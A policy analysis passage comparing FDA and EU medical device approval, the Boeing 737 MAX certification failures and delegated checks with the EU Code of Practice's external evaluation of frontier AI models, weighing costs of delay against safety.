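*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) takes the costs from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young device companies. The companies were estimating the burden of rules they had to follow, so the figures may be high.

Full approval of a medical device can require long trials. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 innovative devices that the FDA approved after a priority review between 2006 and 2013. The median length of the main trials was three years, and the longest took about seven.

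A company with a Class II device can usually avoid such a trial by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The older device may never have gone through a trial either, because it was on sale before the 1976 law or was itself cleared by comparison with an even older one. A series of individually acceptable changes can therefore produce a device very different from any that doctors have tested. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged this procedure insufficient to assure safety.

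The EU's Code of Practice exempts "similarly safe or safer" AI models from external evaluation in much the same way, and it too accepts some older products because they were on sale before the rules existed. The Code is stricter about long chains of comparisons, since any newer reference model must have gone through the full assessment. But the FDA decides whether two devices are equivalent, while AI developers judge the similarity of their own models. An FDA official who doubts the comparison can keep the device off the market, whereas the AI Office may not see the developer's argument until the day of release.

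Clearance by similarity can also discourage improvements. *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), an opinion piece on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that manufacturers often avoid the latest technology because it would threaten their claim of equivalence, so patients get devices that are less safe and cost more to make. An AI developer could face the same choice if a safer design also made its model much better at general tasks, because the model would no longer qualify for the lighter check. Losing that option would matter much less, though, because the developer would face a few weeks with external evaluators instead of a three-year trial.

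### The cost of going first

The first device of its kind has no older device to compare it with. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that in American approvals between 1977 and 2007, the first company to enter a new device market spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months more, in the approval process than the companies that followed. This implies that approval took about 28 months for the first company and 21 for the others.

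Stern estimated that the extra wait cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts this at $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million. A large manufacturer can afford this, but a small one may run out of money while waiting. Smith School of Business' *counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that small companies were less likely to introduce the first device of a kind.

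Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, so novelty explains little of the delay. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* draws on her distinction between uncertainty about how a product works and uncertainty about the content and format of the application. Regulators can reduce the second kind fairly cheaply, and Stern recommended timely guidance and better communication.

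The first AI developer whose model reaches a new level of danger is in much the same position as the first maker of a stent. If the AI Office takes months to decide what evidence it wants about, say, a model that can attack well-defended networks, the first developer bears the delay and later developers benefit from the decision. The office could reduce that burden by advising the first developer early.

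### What happened when the FDA relaxed its checks

Rogers used difference-in-differences, the same method as the GDPR investment study, to compare devices that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar devices that stayed where they were. Companies could rarely predict which devices the FDA would move or when, so they were less likely to have changed their plans in advance. Soft contact lenses, for example, moved from Class III to Class II in 1994 after nearly a decade of deliberation.

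The FDA moved twelve of the studied device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and submissions of new devices then rose by roughly 140% to 340%, depending on the comparison. Later inventors also cited the patents more often, so the increase was not just in trivial patents. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* puts the increase at 15 patents a year for each device type, from a base of 8.

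The number of companies submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600%, from one every ten years for each type of device to about seven. The companies with the least experience of FDA delays increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. This is good evidence that an expensive check favours companies that already know the regulator. However, the check these companies avoided cost about $75 million, far more than an AI assessment is likely to cost.

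Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths after these twelve moves, but his preferred comparison suggests a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler called the safety results mixed and somewhat noisy. The study covered so few device types that it could easily have missed a real increase in harm.

The results were better when the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I. Hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% relative to comparison devices. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the reclassified devices fell by 32%, or by 14% when Rogers used human coders instead of a language model to match devices with procedures.

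Rogers thinks safety improved because of lawsuits. A manufacturer whose device had FDA clearance could cite the clearance as a defence in court. Once the device needed no clearance, the manufacturer lost this defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Large companies improved the most, while small ones could escape some damages by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed its checks on other devices in 2015, after the legal defence was gone, Rogers detected no change in safety.

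Official approval for AI models could therefore make developers less careful if courts treated it as a defence. But lawsuits are a weak substitute for safety checks when a company couldn't pay the damages. Rogers suggests requiring small manufacturers to buy insurance, so that the insurer has a reason to check their safety. That could work for an AI developer whose model might cause €100 million of damage, but it is much harder to imagine an insurer covering a pandemic.

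The age of the technology also matters. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops making safety worse once that type of device has existed for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the figure is 63 years. These exact ages deserve little trust because they come from fitting a line through scattered results, but the pattern makes sense, since doctors and engineers need time to learn how a device fails. Developers and regulators haven't had that time with AI models that have a new dangerous ability. His results are a reason to relax checks on well-understood kinds of model, but not on frontier models.

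For high-risk, groundbreaking devices, Rogers himself calls review before sale a compelling approach, citing Grennan and Town (2020). They studied coronary stents, which manufacturers could sell in Europe with much less testing than in the United States. Testing gave doctors more information about which stents worked, but it delayed new ones and made them more expensive to launch. Grennan and Town weighed these effects in a model of the market and found that American requirements were about as strict as they should be, and that Europe would have benefited from more testing.

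A stent trial is worth waiting for partly because doctors may use its results for years, whereas the results of a study of a single AI model are rarely useful for that long.

### Europe runs out of certifiers

Europe did adopt stricter testing in its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which demanded stronger clinical evidence, covered more software and moved many products into higher-risk classes. The law followed a scandal over a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In the EU, manufacturers of riskier devices pay private certifiers, called notified bodies, to check their products. A certifier had approved the French company's quality system, so legislators also made it harder for certifiers to qualify.

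There were too few certifiers for the EU's new medical device rules. A manufacturer can't sell a riskier device without a certificate, so a shortage of certifiers directly delays sales. Legislators first postponed the start of the rules from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Older devices then had until May 2024 to get new certificates, but in 2023 legislators extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 and sign a contract with a certifier by that September.

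MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, surveyed manufacturers in 2024 and reported that certification took 19 to 22 months on average. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev caution in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) that companies chose whether to respond and that the survey's figures don't add up properly. The table compares the survey's medians for large companies with the time limits that will apply from February 2027. The stages don't match exactly, and certifiers may pause the countdown a limited number of times.

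| Stage of checking the technical documents | Time reported in the survey | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review starts | 6 months | 30 days |
| The review | 13.7 months | 90 days |
| Issuing the certificate | About 4 months | 20 days |

About 40% of the time passed either before anyone reviewed the documents or after the reviewers had recommended approval, though the total is rough because it comes from adding medians. Shortening those stages would not require weaker evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce uprościć przepisy o wyrobach medycznych* gives a somewhat shorter total of 13 to 18 months and reports that American approval of AI-based devices takes about 140 days on average.

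Manufacturers say they have withdrawn older, low-profit products because new certificates would cost too much. According to a separate voluntary survey, they also increasingly seek their first approval outside the EU. Before the regulation, companies could often sell in Europe first because its rules were lighter. Manufacturers who want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate, and Azamatov and colleagues point out that no public record yet links a product's disappearance to its certification. But the Commission's own evaluation found that the regulation had hurt competitiveness and patient care, and its surveys confirm that companies have discontinued some devices.

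Azamatov and colleagues also describe an economic model of how much the lost time matters. In it, giving Class III devices three more years of protection from copying would raise development work for the EU by about 13% if the EU were the only market. With the American market included, total development work would rise by 5.6%. These simulations estimate the effect of a possible remedy, not how much innovation Europe has lost.

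In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the regulation. The plan would move some devices, including reusable surgical instruments, to lower classes and replace fixed five-year certificate renewals with risk-based reviews, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. New devices for unmet medical needs would get a faster route. The health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, complained that a screwdriver for fitting a pacemaker can fall into the same class as the pacemaker.

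The certifiers object that the reform would increase the risk to public health, Yeo (2026) reports in *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*. They would lose work under the reform, but they also know what manufacturers' applications look like. The European Parliament's health committee backed the reform by 28 votes to 3 on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament expects to vote in mid-December and must then negotiate with the member states.

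The new time limits do not depend on this reform, but they do not provide for more reviewers. When the FDA promised faster decisions on drugs in 1992, it also received fees to hire staff. Without more staff, European certifiers may turn away applicants or rush their reviews. From 2028 they must publish their review times and fees, so manufacturers will be able to compare certifiers.

The Code of Practice avoids this kind of queue for AI models by letting a developer release without an external evaluator if it can't find a qualified one. If the EU required an external evaluator's approval before there were enough evaluators, AI developers would probably face queues like those device manufacturers faced. It would be better to build up the supply of evaluators first and require their approval later if the evidence supports it.

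### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

An American manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly its new type of airliner. The agency lets manufacturers choose employees to check parts of the design on its behalf, and those employees stay on the company's payroll. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. Congress was unlikely to pay for that, and Boeing's engineers often knew more about the company's aircraft than anyone in the government.

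Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a new version of a 1967 aircraft, so it mainly had to justify what had changed. The MAX's larger engines affected how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the horizontal tail at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change.

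Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the differences between the MAX and older 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee. The Justice Department later charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government, because two Boeing pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided on training. The manuals for airline pilots did not explain MCAS.

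In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing another 157 people.

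The FAA had used company employees for decades while flying became much safer, so delegating the checks didn't make the crashes inevitable. But the agency no longer knew enough to decide what it could safely delegate. By November 2016, Boeing's unit was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of the responding employees who checked designs for the FAA reported undue pressure.

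The EU gives AI developers more freedom to check their own products than Boeing had. The Boeing employees who did the checks formally acted for the FAA, which could take a task back, whereas the people who test a model for its developer answer only to the developer. The Boeing employees still had to worry that a bad result would hurt their careers, which is another reason for a public body to choose and pay the outside evaluators of AI models.

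The MAX also shows why regulators need to know about late changes. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after first describing it to the FAA. Late training or new tools can similarly make an AI model more capable after its main tests. A developer should have to tell the AI Office promptly what has changed since testing and whether it repeated the affected tests. That would take little work and be more useful than a longer report on the earlier version.

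American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. In January 2020, ten months into the grounding, Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, mainly compensation for airlines and higher production costs. It had just reported its first annual loss in more than 20 years. In January 2021 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it to airlines. A proper review of MCAS before launch would probably have been much shorter than the grounding, though nobody knows how long it would have taken.

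### When other countries stop accepting a certificate

An FAA certificate helps Boeing sell aircraft abroad as well as at home. Before the crashes, foreign regulators usually accepted most of the FAA's work on American aircraft, and the FAA accepted much of Europe's work on Airbus. A manufacturer could therefore sell to airlines almost everywhere after one demanding review.

That trust disappeared quickly. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the EU followed a day later, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the crash. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France for analysis instead of the United States.

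The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, but the European regulator conducted its own review and test flights and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the plane until January 2023. Trade disputes with Washington may have lengthened the Chinese delay, but the FAA's mistakes gave China a defensible reason for it.

Congress kept the delegation system when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it and give these employees advisers from its own staff. It can fine supervisors who pressure them. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must examine the assumptions behind critical design features before it delegates work on them.

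These reforms have not removed the conflict of interest. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its checking unit, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example over pay. The FAA's foreign counterparts have also continued to examine new Boeing aircraft more closely, so the company now has to satisfy several regulators on questions that the FAA used to settle alone.

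European device manufacturers have also benefited from the EU's CE mark, which many countries treat as a sign of quality, according to Azamatov and colleagues. Delays in getting the mark can therefore hold up exports too. AI developers have no equivalent yet. A European developer can send its Model Report to officials in Brazil or South Korea, but the report is the company's judgement of its own model. If the AI Office checked such reports thoroughly enough for other governments to rely on them, a developer like Mistral could do one assessment and use it in many markets. That could save it more time than the assessment took, particularly if it would otherwise have to pass different tests for several governments.
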